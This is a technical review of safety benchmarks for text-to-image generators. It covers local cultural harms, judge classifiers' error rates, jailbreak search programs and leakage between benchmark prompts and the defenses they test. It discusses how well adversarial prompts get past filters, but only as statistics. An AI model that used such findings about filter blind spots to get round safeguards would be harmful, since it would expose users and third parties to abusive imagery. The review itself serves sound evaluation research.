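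But a translated list contains only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. Suppose the school service opens in India and the testers translate "a man smoking a cigarette" into Hindi. The new prompt tests whether the filter knows the Hindi word for a cigarette, but not whether it knows the bidi, a thin hand-rolled smoke wrapped in a leaf, because no English prompt mentioned one. The problem is more serious for slurs, extremist symbols and insulting gestures. A literal translation of an English slur may mean nothing in the other language, while the slurs that people there use are missing from the list.

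Laws also differ between countries. German law bans the symbols of certain organizations, and Indian courts have treated particular acts as insults to members of lower castes. A tester in California may mistake a picture of such an act for an ordinary village scene.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) produced safety data in several languages, including ones with little available text. It reports that prompts adapted to a local culture revealed failures in leading open language models that translated prompts had missed. Image generators could behave differently, but it is hard to see why translation would work better for pictures.

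### Prompts from four places

PLACES, the collection from Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, is the largest attempt so far to have local people write the prompts for image generators. Rastogi and colleagues let participants use whatever language they preferred, and worked with students in places such as Kano and Mangalore rather than in the biggest cities.

The harms differ clearly from those in the pooled collections. Stereotypes and bias were the most common type, and sexual content remained rare. Hate and harassment based on ethnicity were especially common in prompts containing Hausa or Yoruba, while religion was more prominent in the Indian submissions. Participants also reported images of people breaking local laws or customs, such as keeping a peacock as a pet in India or using the Indian flag as a couch cover.

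Some of these reports need checking, since participants' local knowledge is useful mainly for the places where they live. One participant objected to a picture of someone chewing gum in Singapore because chewing it was illegal, but Singapore bans importing and selling most gum, not chewing it.

Surprisingly, more of the prompts in Adversarial Nibbler, the older collection, contained a culturally specific term (74%) than did those in PLACES (58%). Many of Adversarial Nibbler's terms referred to art, as its volunteers often named artists. PLACES had more references to food, places, rituals, social relations and law. A count of cultural references is therefore a poor measure of how well a collection covers local harms.

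Rastogi and colleagues found between 25 and 55 languages at each site, compared with 21 in Adversarial Nibbler. These numbers probably have the same weakness as the Swahili count. The analysis lists Japanese and Indonesian among the most frequent languages spoken in the regions, which can hardly be right for Ghana, Nigeria and India. It also reports that 42.2% of Adversarial Nibbler's prompts switch languages mid-sentence, which is surprisingly high for a contest with mostly North American and European participants. Foreign names in English sentences could explain much of that figure.

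Mixing languages had made Perspective less consistent but not clearly more lenient. Rastogi and colleagues ran the same test with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, and mixing made it slightly more lenient as well as less consistent. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the prompts after translation into English and 4.9% in their original mixed form. Of the prompts it flagged in English, it passed 39% in the original, but it also flagged some originals that it passed in translation. It passed about 95% of the prompts in both forms, so it missed most of what the participants had reported.

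### Ordinary scenes with a local meaning

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from documented local symbols and uses a language model to write prompts around them. It covers East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America. Its sources include catalogs of hate symbols, court cases on caste insults, reports by Germany's domestic intelligence service and lists of coded political terms from the Chinese internet.

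Each symbol, gesture or practice needed at least two independent sources, and had to be visible in a picture and look unremarkable to outsiders. Two student researchers for each region, at least one a native speaker, then had to agree that it was harmful there. One language-model agent wrote everyday scenes around the accepted items. Another checked that each scene matched the documented item, looked harmless to outsiders and stayed within the item's type of harm. Finally, a native speaker from the region reviewed every prompt the researchers wanted to keep.

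The resulting collection has 10,709 prompts in ten categories. Political harm is the largest category, at 24%, and together with hate and religious harm it makes up about half. Only 6% of the prompts are sexual, compared with half of Bavalatti and colleagues' pool. A further 2,648 prompts, used as a comparison, describe harms that anyone would recognize.

Jang and colleagues then had a language model score each prompt for harm from 0 to 10. The model scored each prompt seven times, once without any cultural background and six times in the role of an anthropologist from one of the regions, with a short description of that region's history and norms. The local prompts averaged 7.74 when the model had the background for their region and 6.92 when it had none. For the comparison prompts, the two averages differed by only 0.02.

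The regional knowledge given to a judge affects its scores, beyond any effect of telling it to think like a local anthropologist. Jang and colleagues tested this because the role alone might make the judge look harder for hidden meanings. They kept the East Asian role and changed the description of the region. The average score was 7.67 with the correct description, 7.45 with no description and 7.16 with the European one.

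Giving the judge cultural background has a fairly small effect, and its size depends on the model. Without it, the judge still gave the local prompts nearly 7 out of 10, perhaps because every judge's instructions named the type of harm to look for. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, cultural background raised scores by 0.40 for local East Asian prompts, but also by 0.20 for the comparison prompts, so half of the rise had nothing to do with hidden local meanings. The judges also scored descriptions of the prompts, not finished images, so the scores don't show how often a generator would draw the offending detail.

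Jang and colleagues report that 96.3% of a sample of their local prompts got past both the text and image filters of five image-generation systems. They contrast this with success rates of 0.6% to 55.2% for programs that search for adversarial prompts. The comparison is unfair because those programs search for ways to produce content that the filters were built to stop, whereas the local prompts describe ordinary scenes that the filters' rules may well allow. Blocking these prompts everywhere would be over-refusal in every region where the scene is harmless. The result does show that a single worldwide filter can't satisfy all six regions, but nobody can call the 96.3% a failure rate until a company has decided which local rules to apply and where.

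CuRSE-Bench covers local harms, but all its prompts are in English and it has no African, Central Asian or Oceanian region. Leng and colleagues tested prompts in a language other than English, but took the harms from an English list. PLACES combines local harms with local languages, but many of its submissions show things that few services would prohibit. A test of how a generator handles, say, Hindi requests for images that are seriously harmful in India would have to draw on all three.

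### Edits of real people's photographs

A list of text prompts would miss some kinds of harm even if it covered every language, because many image generators also accept an image and an instruction to change it. If a pupil uploads a picture of a cartoon dragon and asks the school service to add a cigarette, the result breaks a rule but hurts nobody. The same instruction with a photograph of a teacher produces false evidence against a real person. Because the text is identical, no label on it can be correct for both cases.

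Fake intimate images are the most serious version of this problem. In Bavalatti and colleagues' pool, 9,222 prompts are labeled "non-consensual nudity", about a sixth of all the sexual prompts. But you can rarely tell from a photograph's caption whether the person in it consented. Prompts with this label can't test whether a service would undress someone in an uploaded picture.

Governments have begun to treat such edits as a separate problem. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives British police guidance on new offences that cover tools for creating or sharing fake intimate images. A benchmark for edits would need photographs as well as instructions, and permission from everyone shown. Each instruction would have to be tested on many photographs, since a system may protect famous people but not unknown ones. With 100 instructions and 50 photographs,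 that makes 5,000 pairs. Publishing the photographs would also expose the volunteers in them to the misuse that the benchmark tests for.

### Images that are harmful only together

A set of images can also convey a meaning that none of them conveys alone. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* gives the example of three images showing scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each would be acceptable in a health leaflet, but in sequence they suggest a suicide.

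The usual unsafe rates can't register this, because the judge sees one image at a time. A benchmark would have to judge whole sets.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* contains 1,434 sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. The sets cover seven categories, the largest being regulated goods (289) and hate and extremism (270). For most sets, a language model wrote a harmful scenario, then divided its visible elements among several harmless descriptions, which Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Dev turned into images. Three language models checked that the sets met both conditions, and people reviewed those on which the models disagreed.

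When the pictures in each set were joined into a single image, OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 16% of the unsafe sets in the test portion. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94%, but it also flagged about a third of the safe sets, which shows that a judge looking for stories will also find them in innocent pictures. The collection is meant for moderating social media posts, so it doesn't measure how readily a generator would help someone make an unsafe set. Such sets are also harder to detect for a generator, because a user can request the pictures on different days or from different services.

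### Child-abuse material and the law on testing

The law is an obstacle to benchmarking sexual images of children, because generating the images that a benchmark would count is a crime in Britain and many other countries. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that British law at the time prevented developers from testing whether their own systems would produce such images.

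In November 2025 the British government proposed a "technology testing defence" as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). It would protect authorized people who test AI systems for child-abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. In the House of Lords debate on November 27, the government argued that developers and public safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from such tests (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). CARE mentions technology companies and child protection charities as the likely testers.

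The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April 29, 2026. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), also describes a new offence covering AI models optimized to create child-abuse material. It is unclear whether the testing defence had come into force by the end of 2026.

Even when it applies, the defence will not make a public benchmark possible, because it covers only authorized testers. Other researchers can't repeat their measurements or lawfully check which prompts work, the way Zhang and colleagues did for T2I-RiskyPrompt. Outsiders can send text to a prompt filter that runs without a generator and count how much it blocks, but this doesn't show what the generator would have drawn from the requests that got through. A published unsafe rate, however low, is therefore not evidence about child-abuse material unless an authorized tester has checked for that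 material.

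## Classifiers that label the prompts and score the images

Leng and colleagues had 82,880 images to judge when they compared seven generators. At five seconds per image, one person would need about 115 hours to look at them all, so most researchers use software to judge them. The software makes mistakes, and their size depends on the type of harm, the generator and the settings.

### How the common judges work

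NudeNet detects body parts in an image and returns each part's name, its position and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researcher decides which parts count as nudity and how high the confidence must be. There is no agreed threshold, so two researchers can run the same I2P prompts on the same generator and report different amounts of nudity. Suppose three pictures each show an exposed breast, which NudeNet detects with confidences of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8. All three count as nude at a threshold of 0.3, but only one does at 0.6.

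The threshold can also determine whether concept erasure seems to work. If an erasure method only makes bodies blurrier, and the detector's typical confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a typical image will no longer be flagged as nudity at a threshold of 0.6 but will still be flagged at 0.3.

Q16, Stable Diffusion's image filter and the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier all use CLIP to turn the picture into numbers. Q16 checks whether those numbers are closer to a reference point for acceptable pictures or to one for objectionable pictures, both fitted to photographs whose moral content people had rated. Stable Diffusion's filter blocks any picture that is too close to one of about 20 listed concepts, such as "nude". The *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier adds a small trained component for each type of harm.

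Each of these classifiers covers only some harms. Zhang and colleagues tested Q16 on risky pictures from T2I-RiskyPrompt, and it detected 88.5% of those with blood but only 10.5% of the explicit pornography. A CLIP-based pornography detector detected 97.8% of the explicit pictures and 2.2% of the bloody ones. Researchers therefore often pair Q16 with a nudity detector, as in the I2P paper. The pair covers more harms but also produces the false alarms of both.

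Moderation services, such as those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, return a score for each category on a fixed list. Each company can replace the model behind its service, so papers from different years may have used different classifiers under the same name.

A vision-language model reads a picture together with written instructions, so researchers can give it their own policy, but the wording affects how well it judges. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight judges on about 10,000 pictures from the web and from Lexica, which three of the researchers had labeled by hand. The best overall was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model that newer ones have long since replaced. The judges were scored by F1, which combines the share of unsafe pictures caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect judge. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when the instruction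 only asked whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 when it defined the harms. Telling the model to forget its own definition of "unsafe" raised the score to 0.71. Papers therefore need to report the instructions as well as the model to describe a judge fully.

### How errors change the unsafe rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe images that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe images that it passes. Together they determine the unsafe rate that a benchmark reports:

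$$\text{measured} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true}).$$

Suppose the school service compares two generators, one of which draws smokers in 10% of its images and the other in 30%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The measured rates are

$$0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.16, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.28.$$

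A threefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Even a generator that never drew a smoker would score 10%, because the judge flags one safe image in ten.

The errors can also cancel out. Jin and colleagues tested seven image judges on 6,000 safe and 5,439 unsafe images from ten generators, all checked by hand. The table shows six of the judges. The last two columns give the formula's results for a generator whose true unsafe rate is 10% or 30%.

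| Judge | Unsafe images caught | Safe images flagged | Measured if true rate is 10% | Measured if true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 28.0% |
| *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% | 19.0% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 16.7% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

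When 10% of the images are unsafe, Q16 flags 9.8% of all images, which is almost exactly the true rate. But more than half of the images it flags are safe, and it misses more than half of the unsafe ones. When 30% are unsafe, the rate it gives is little more than half the true rate.

If the two error rates are known, a researcher can reverse the formula:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{measured} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

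The correction magnifies any uncertainty. For Q16, the denominator is about 0.35, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of nearly three points in the corrected rate. For OpenAI's service, the denominator is 0.04, which is too small for the correction to be of any use.

False alarms matter more when a benchmark counts a prompt as unsafe if any of its images is flagged. Q16 flags 6.4% of safe images. If its errors were independent, a prompt with ten safe images would have a 48% chance of being counted as unsafe. The real chance is probably lower, because images from the same prompt resemble each other and Q16 tends to classify them the same way.

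The false-alarm rates in the table may also be too low for a typical benchmark. Jin and colleagues made their safe images from harmless prompts, but the safe images in a benchmark usually come from prompts meant to produce unsafe ones, and many are near misses. The safe images in *UnsafeBench* are more like those in a typical benchmark, because Qu and colleagues found them by searching for unsafe content. In the hate category, Q16 flagged 16.6% of the safe images and GPT-4V flagged 42.5%.

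### Why agreement with people says little

Leng and colleagues chose their main image classifier by comparing three candidates with human labels. Two annotators labeled a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before discussion was a kappa of 0.786, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the final labels on 59.0% of the images, the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%.

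OpenAI's service was the best of the three on this sample, agreeing with the annotators on 89.2% of the 400 images. The paper gives only agreement rates, so we don't know how many of the roughly 43 disagreements were missed unsafe images and how many were false alarms. If 60 images were unsafe and all 43 disagreements were misses, the service caught only 17 of the 60, or 28%. With the same 60 unsafe images, a judge that called every image safe would have agreed with the annotators 85% of the time.

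This may partly explain why the same company's service did so badly in Jin and colleagues' test, where nearly half of the images were unsafe and misses counted heavily. Their test also included disinformation and other harms that the service isn't built to find in pictures, but that can't fully explain the result. Sexual content and physical violence, which the service does cover, made up about 24% of the prompts they sampled from. If the service had caught half of the images in those two categories and nothing else, it would have scored about 12%, three times its actual result. Perhaps the two groups used different versions or settings.

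Giakoumoglou and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They took 1,500 images, 50 for each combination of five generators and six kinds of prompt (their five types of harmful prompt and the original news captions). Eight people rated the images as safe, mild, moderate or extreme for five harms, with at least four ratings per image. The researchers counted ratings of mild or above as unsafe and compared the results with those of three moderation tools, using a threshold of 0.5. The table shows results for two of the tools, OpenAI's service and Amazon's Rekognition.

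| Harm | OpenAI: unsafe images caught | OpenAI: flags that were correct | Rekognition: unsafe images caught | Rekognition: flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 98.2% | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| Violence | 68.6% | 93.4% | 63.4% | 93.7% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 93.3% | 64.9% | 17.5% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's service was rarely wrong when it flagged an image as sexual, but it missed about 70% of the sexual images. Rekognition caught more than twice as many, and a third of its flags were wrong. Google's ShieldGemma found 56% of the hate speech, but fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct.

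Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the tools' limitations persist at every threshold. This is true for stereotypes, where all three tools rank images no better than chance, but it overstates the limitations of OpenAI's scores for sexual content and self-harm. Their AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95 mean that unsafe images nearly always score higher than safe ones. The threshold of 0.5 is too high for these two harms, and a lower one would catch many more unsafe images but raise some false alarms.

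People also have to decide which images count as unsafe. When the researchers counted mild images as safe, the share of sexual images that OpenAI's service caught rose from 30.4% to 44.4%, with no change to the service or its threshold. Some of the apparent misses were images that many people would allow, such as a suggestive pose without nudity.

Human labels are also less reliable for some harms than for others, which limits how well a judge can score when tested against them. The eight raters agreed more on sexual content and violence (a kappa of about 0.85) than on hate speech and stereotypes (about 0.6). They all had a Greek cultural background, so a more varied group might well have agreed less. For the labels in *UnsafeBench*, which cover 11 kinds of harm, kappa was 0.47.

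### The same judge on different generators

The formula keeps generators in the right order if the judge does better than chance and its error rates are the same for all of them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' results suggest that the rates differ between generators. The next table compares the raters' verdicts on 50 images per generator with the share that OpenAI's service flagged among all images from the same kind of prompt.

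| Generator | Violent, gore prompts: people | Violent, gore prompts: OpenAI | Sexual, sexual prompts: people | Sexual, sexual prompts: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 84% | 19.6% | 54% | 45.8% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 94% | 53.8% | 66% | 10.4% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 96% | 76.8% | 50% | 32.6% |
| SD3.5 Large | 98% | 33.2% | 36% | 10.4% |
| SDXL | 74% | 57.6% | 32% | 10.6% |

People found violence in nearly all the gore pictures from Juggernaut-XL and SD3.5 Large. OpenAI's service flagged about four fifths as many for Juggernaut-XL and only a third as many for SD3.5 Large. The samples are small, but when people find violence in 49 of 50 images, the true share of violent images can't be far below that.

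For sexual content, the service flagged AbsoluteReality more than four times as often as FLUX.1 Dev, though people found more sexual images from FLUX.1 Dev. Milder images from FLUX.1 Dev could explain at most part of this mismatch. Across all five generators, the raters called 23 of the 250 images from sexual prompts mild. Even if all 23 came from FLUX.1 Dev, 10 of its 50 images (20%) would still be sexual and not mild, twice the share the service flagged.

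Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that a service whose flags are almost always correct gives a lower bound on the true rate of unsafe images. This holds for each generator separately, but they also use the flags to compare generators. They conclude that models fine-tuned by online communities, such as AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, are more prone to sexual content, although their own raters ranked FLUX.1 Dev first. A low bound may only mean that the service misses many of that generator's unsafe images, so a different service can rank the generators differently.

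The style of the pictures is one possible cause. Qu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 score of 0.833 on sexual photographs from the web but only 0.727 on sexual images from Lexica. The *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier, which was trained on generated images, scored 0.692 on the photographs and 0.815 on the Lexica images. In a small follow-up, they turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings or cut them into grids. Three classifiers trained on real photographs generally recognized fewer of them as the painted style grew stronger or the grid finer.

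Image style could explain some of the results for gore. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' raters considered 1.7% of SD3.5 Large's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 11.1% of Juggernaut-XL's. Style doesn't explain the results for sexual content, where the service did best on AbsoluteReality even though three quarters of that generator's harmful images didn't look realistic at all.

### Automatic labels for prompts

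Some collections also rely on software to decide which prompts are unsafe. Jin and colleagues compared 12 prompt checkers on 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 ordinary unsafe prompts and 2,000 adversarial ones from MMA-Diffusion. The checkers caught between zero and 90.8% of the 5,750 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety model for chatbot conversations, flagged nothing. GPT-4o caught the most but also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. With a few labeled examples added to its instructions, it caught 86.7% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones.

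A classifier that flags too many prompts and one that flags too few both produce poor labels. On the ordinary unsafe prompts, GPT-4o without examples caught about 90% and OpenAI's moderation service about 30%. Suppose both performed the same way on 100,000 gallery prompts, of which 5,000 were unsafe. GPT-4o would catch about 4,500 of the unsafe prompts but also flag about 52,000 harmless ones, so only 8% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe. OpenAI's service would flag only about 130 harmless prompts, so 92% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe, but it would catch only about 1,500 of the 5,000.

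The missing prompts would also be concentrated in certain harms. The service caught 70% of sexual prompts but only 16% of disinformation prompts, 12% of prompts about illegal activities and 5% of prompts that infringe copyright. A collection labeled this way would contain mostly sexual and violent prompts, even if the gallery had plenty of others. Google's text moderation, by contrast, caught 93% of prompts about illegal activities and 71% of sexual prompts. Researchers who labeled the same gallery with different services could therefore reach different conclusions about what its users want.

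These figures measure only how closely a checker agrees with people who read the text, and people disagree about prompts too, as Adversarial Nibbler's raters did.

### Telling the judge what to look for

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the image judge by giving it a narrower question. The judge, a small vision-language model called Qwen2.5-VL-3B, receives the image and T2I-RiskyPrompt's handwritten description of what makes images from the prompt risky. It outputs only whether the two match. If they don't, the image counts as safe.

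The model recognized 71.0% of the risky pictures on average when given a general definition of each category, and 91.8% when given the specific descriptions. The biggest gains were in categories that are hard to define visually. For illegal trade, the rate rose from 2.4% to 86.0%, because a description of cash changing hands inside a folded newspaper shows what an unauthorized sale of restricted goods can look like, which the general definition doesn't explain.

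Zhang and colleagues call the 91.8% figure accuracy, but it is apparently only sensitivity. In the same test, the pornography detector scored 0.1% on pictures of political figures. It flags almost none of these, so it would have scored much higher if many of them had been safe. The test pictures must therefore have been almost all risky, and a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

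The method's false positive rate is therefore unknown. The question names the risky object, which could lead a small model to report a weapon where there is only a blurry hand. A prompt counts as risky if either of its two images is flagged, so a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of safe images would wrongly count almost 10% of the prompts with two safe images as risky. This would barely change rates of around 80% or 90%, but it could account for much of the rate that remains after a strong safety method is applied.

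Models can also do worse with the narrow question on harms that the general definition already covers well. All six vision-language models that Zhang and colleagues tested became worse at recognizing explicit pornography when given the specific descriptions. Most lost between one and six percentage points, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 91.4% to 60.4%. A list of specific elements can leave out something that any reasonable definition of pornography would include.

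A judge that checks only for the harms listed with a prompt misses any other kind. Suppose the school service's list for the film detective mentions a cigarette, and a new generator draws him without one but with a bullet wound. The judge finds no cigarette and records a safe picture. Such cases are common enough to matter. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues' raters checked every image for all five harms, they found violence in 17% of the pictures from sexual prompts and sexual content in 8% of those from gore prompts. Of the pictures from self-harm prompts, 72% contained violence and only 34% contained self-harm.

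The specific descriptions work well for testing whether a generator carried out a particular request. To measure how often it produces anything unsafe, a tester would also have to ask the judge a general question and count a picture as unsafe if either answer is yes. That would catch some of the missed harms, but it would add the general question's false alarms to those of the specific one. The tester would have to measure both false-alarm rates on safe pictures that people had checked.

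## How test prompts enter the training of what they test

Leakage occurs when developers use a benchmark's prompts, its categories, or close copies of them to build the system that the benchmark later tests. Developers need unsafe prompts to build a defense, and the public collections of these prompts are also the standard tests, so leakage seldom involves cheating.

Leakage takes four forms. A defense and its benchmark can share a list of harms, or a defense can be trained on prompts written the same way as the test prompts. A new benchmark can take its prompts from an older one. Finally, pictures from public galleries and the prompts used to make them can end up in the training data of generators and judges.

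### One list of harms for the defense and the test

Schramowski and colleagues published I2P together with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a defense that steers Stable Diffusion away from a written list of 20 unwanted concepts. At each step, the network estimates the noise three times: with the user's prompt, with the list, and with no text at all. Leaving out some refinements, the rule is

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\Big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t) - \mu\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, h) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)\Big],$$

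where $z_t$ is the half-finished picture, $c$ the encoded prompt, $h$ the encoded list and $s$ the guidance scale. The factor $\mu$ is zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling the picture toward the listed concepts.

Of the 20 concepts, 14 match I2P's published search keywords word for word. The other six are "harm", "blood", "weapons", "child abuse", "brutality" and "cruelty". For each category, the table shows how many keywords are among the 20 concepts, and the share of images that were inappropriate without SLD and with SLD at its second-strongest setting.

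| I2P category | Keywords on SLD's list | Without SLD | With SLD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1 of 1 | 40% | 15% | 63% |
| Harassment | 1 of 4 | 34% | 13% | 62% |
| Violence | 3 of 4 | 43% | 17% | 60% |
| Self-harm | 1 of 4 | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 2 of 4 | 35% | 9% | 74% |
| Shocking images | 2 of 4 | 52% | 20% | 62% |
| Illegal activity | 4 of 4 | 34% | 9% | 74% |

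The categories with the most keywords on the list didn't improve most, which suggests that the shared words don't explain SLD's results. Self-harm, with one of its four keywords on the list, improved as much as illegal activity, with all four. This is only a rough check, because SLD applies the whole list to every prompt, and a word such as "blood" can help in several categories.

SLD also worked on prompts that didn't come from the keyword searches. On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40% to 10%. But many of those images show only random letters, which Q16 tends to flag, so the drop may have little to do with harm. A better check used neutral prompts about people from 50 countries and counted only exposed genitalia. There, SLD reduced the share of nude images from 35% to about 9%, almost the same reduction as for I2P's sexual prompts.

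An innocent explanation for the overlap is that Schramowski and colleagues based the list on the content policies of services such as DALL·E, and I2P's definition of an inappropriate image also resembles OpenAI's policy. SLD's good results probably don't depend on the shared words. The main drawback of a shared list is that the benchmark can't reveal harms missing from both the list and the keywords. Neither mentions copyright or disinformation, for instance, so a perfect score on I2P would be no evidence about them.

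### Trained and tested on one family of prompts

Liu and colleagues trained the prompt filter Latent Guard on CoPro. Its AUC was 0.985 on prompts containing one of its training concepts and 0.944 on prompts containing one of the 145 held-out concepts. It fell to 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on I2P prompts mixed with harmless captions.

Some of this drop would occur even without leakage, because many I2P prompts have harmless wording and no text filter could separate them perfectly from ordinary captions. The researchers also tested a general language model that had not been trained on CoPro, whose results give an idea of how hard each collection is. The table shows the share of prompts that each method classified correctly.

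| Test prompts | Latent Guard | Language model | Plain word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro, training concepts | 86.8% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| CoPro, held-out concepts | 86.7% | 74.6% | 89.5% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 79.4% | 75.2% | 47.2% |
| I2P and harmless captions | 70.1% | 65.0% | 48.5% |

Latent Guard beats the language model by 12 points on CoPro, for both training concepts and held-out ones. On the two outside collections, it leads by only four or five points. Seven or eight points of its lead on CoPro therefore seem to come from familiarity with that dataset, which the test on held-out concepts did not reveal. The true figure could be higher, because Liu and colleagues readjusted Latent Guard's threshold on each outside collection, which an operator couldn't do without labeled prompts from real users.

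The held-out test is so easy because Latent Guard's list of forbidden concepts contained exactly the 145 concepts that the prompts were about. Searching the prompts for those words worked better than the filter did. On the outside collections, both methods used the 578 training concepts, and word matching got fewer than half of the prompts right. When the researchers dropped half of those concepts, Latent Guard's accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion fell from 79.4% to 60.0%. The filter can handle concepts it wasn't trained on, but the operator still has to think of them and add them to the list.

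Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard, which changes the generator itself, on CoProV2 prompts for all 723 concepts. Their main test used other CoProV2 prompts for the same concepts, and they also ran I2P and Unsafe Diffusion as outside tests. The table gives the share of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| Test prompts | No defense | SLD | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
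| CoProV2 | 51% | 27% | 7% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52% | 30% | 16% |
| I2P | 36% | 19% | 11% |

AlignGuard has the lowest rate of flagged images on all three prompt collections, so leakage can't fully explain its lead, but it probably makes the lead look bigger. Without a defense, the rates on CoProV2 and Unsafe Diffusion are nearly the same. With AlignGuard, the rate on Unsafe Diffusion is more than twice the rate on CoProV2. The gap is much smaller with SLD, which received only the names of CoProV2's seven categories in this comparison. AlignGuard produced about a quarter as many flagged images as SLD on CoProV2, but more than half as many on the outside collections.

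Differences of a few points may be due to chance. When the researchers trained AlignGuard on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, the flagged shares were 10%, 16%, 17% and 7%, respectively. They conclude that more data helps, but the version trained on 10% of the data did better than the one trained on 50%.

Holding out whole categories wouldn't have revealed the gap either. Across AlignGuard's seven single-category modules, the flagged share averaged 16% on a module's own category and 19% on the other six, compared with 51% without a defense. All seven categories used the same language model, instruction and pair of judges. A test set from a different source is therefore harder and more useful than a new category from the same source.

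Tests with different names can use the same prompts. Liu and colleagues ran four search programs, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and P4D, on CoProV2's test prompts, and AlignGuard kept the flagged share between 7% and 12%. Because the prompts came from CoProV2, these results are further evidence about CoProV2 rather than results on four more outside benchmarks.

### The family tree

More datasets derive from I2P than from any other benchmark. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) notes that researchers widely use I2P to evaluate attacks and that several papers on defenses built their own adversarial prompts from it. The *P4D supplementary material* describes a plan to publish the prompts the P4D search found as an "enhanced I2P dataset", which supports the view that the P4D file consists mostly of I2P prompts.

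Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) used I2P to test judges in *MJ-BENCH*. They had GPT-3.5 select I2P prompts about crime, shocking scenes and disgusting scenes, and remove the one or two most toxic words from each. SDXL then made one picture from the original prompt and one from the cleaned version, and human experts checked each pair. A good judge should prefer the picture from the cleaned prompt.

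Chen and colleagues also used the judges' feedback to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer could choose a judge for its score on these pairs, train a generator with that judge's feedback and then test the generator on I2P. I2P would then have influenced the training, even though the generator was not trained on any I2P prompts.

| Collection | What it shares with older collections |
|---|---|
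| P4D | Apparently I2P prompts, as starting points for its search |
| T2VSafetyBench | Prompts from existing datasets and from search programs |
| Six-CD | Prompts from I2P, MMA-Diffusion, Unsafe Diffusion and a fourth collection |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | Prompts from I2P, T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora, rewritten by GPT-4o |
| JailbreakDiffBench | 1,335 prompts from I2P, 806 from DiffusionDB, 183 from SneakyPrompt and 122 from 4chan, among others |
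| MJ-Bench | I2P prompts, turned into pairs of pictures |
| CoPro, CoProV2, Wukong-Demons | I2P's seven categories, but not its prompts |

Some collections with no direct link still share a source. Zhang and colleagues point out that I2P and part of Unsafe Diffusion both come from Lexica.

Suppose a developer tunes a prompt filter on I2P, and it then blocks 95% of I2P prompts but only 50% of unsafe prompts from other sources. The filter would block about 66% of the 3,750 unsafe prompts in JailbreakDiffBench, because 36% of them come from I2P. The developer could present this as a result on an independent benchmark, but it would overstate the filter's performance on unfamiliar prompts by 16 percentage points.

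More relatives don't help much. Suppose each benchmark's score differs from the true value by some error, and the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging $n$ such scores is then worth as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five benchmarks are worth only 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.25. The actual correlation is unknown. It will be higher if the benchmarks also share a judge, as many of them share Q16.

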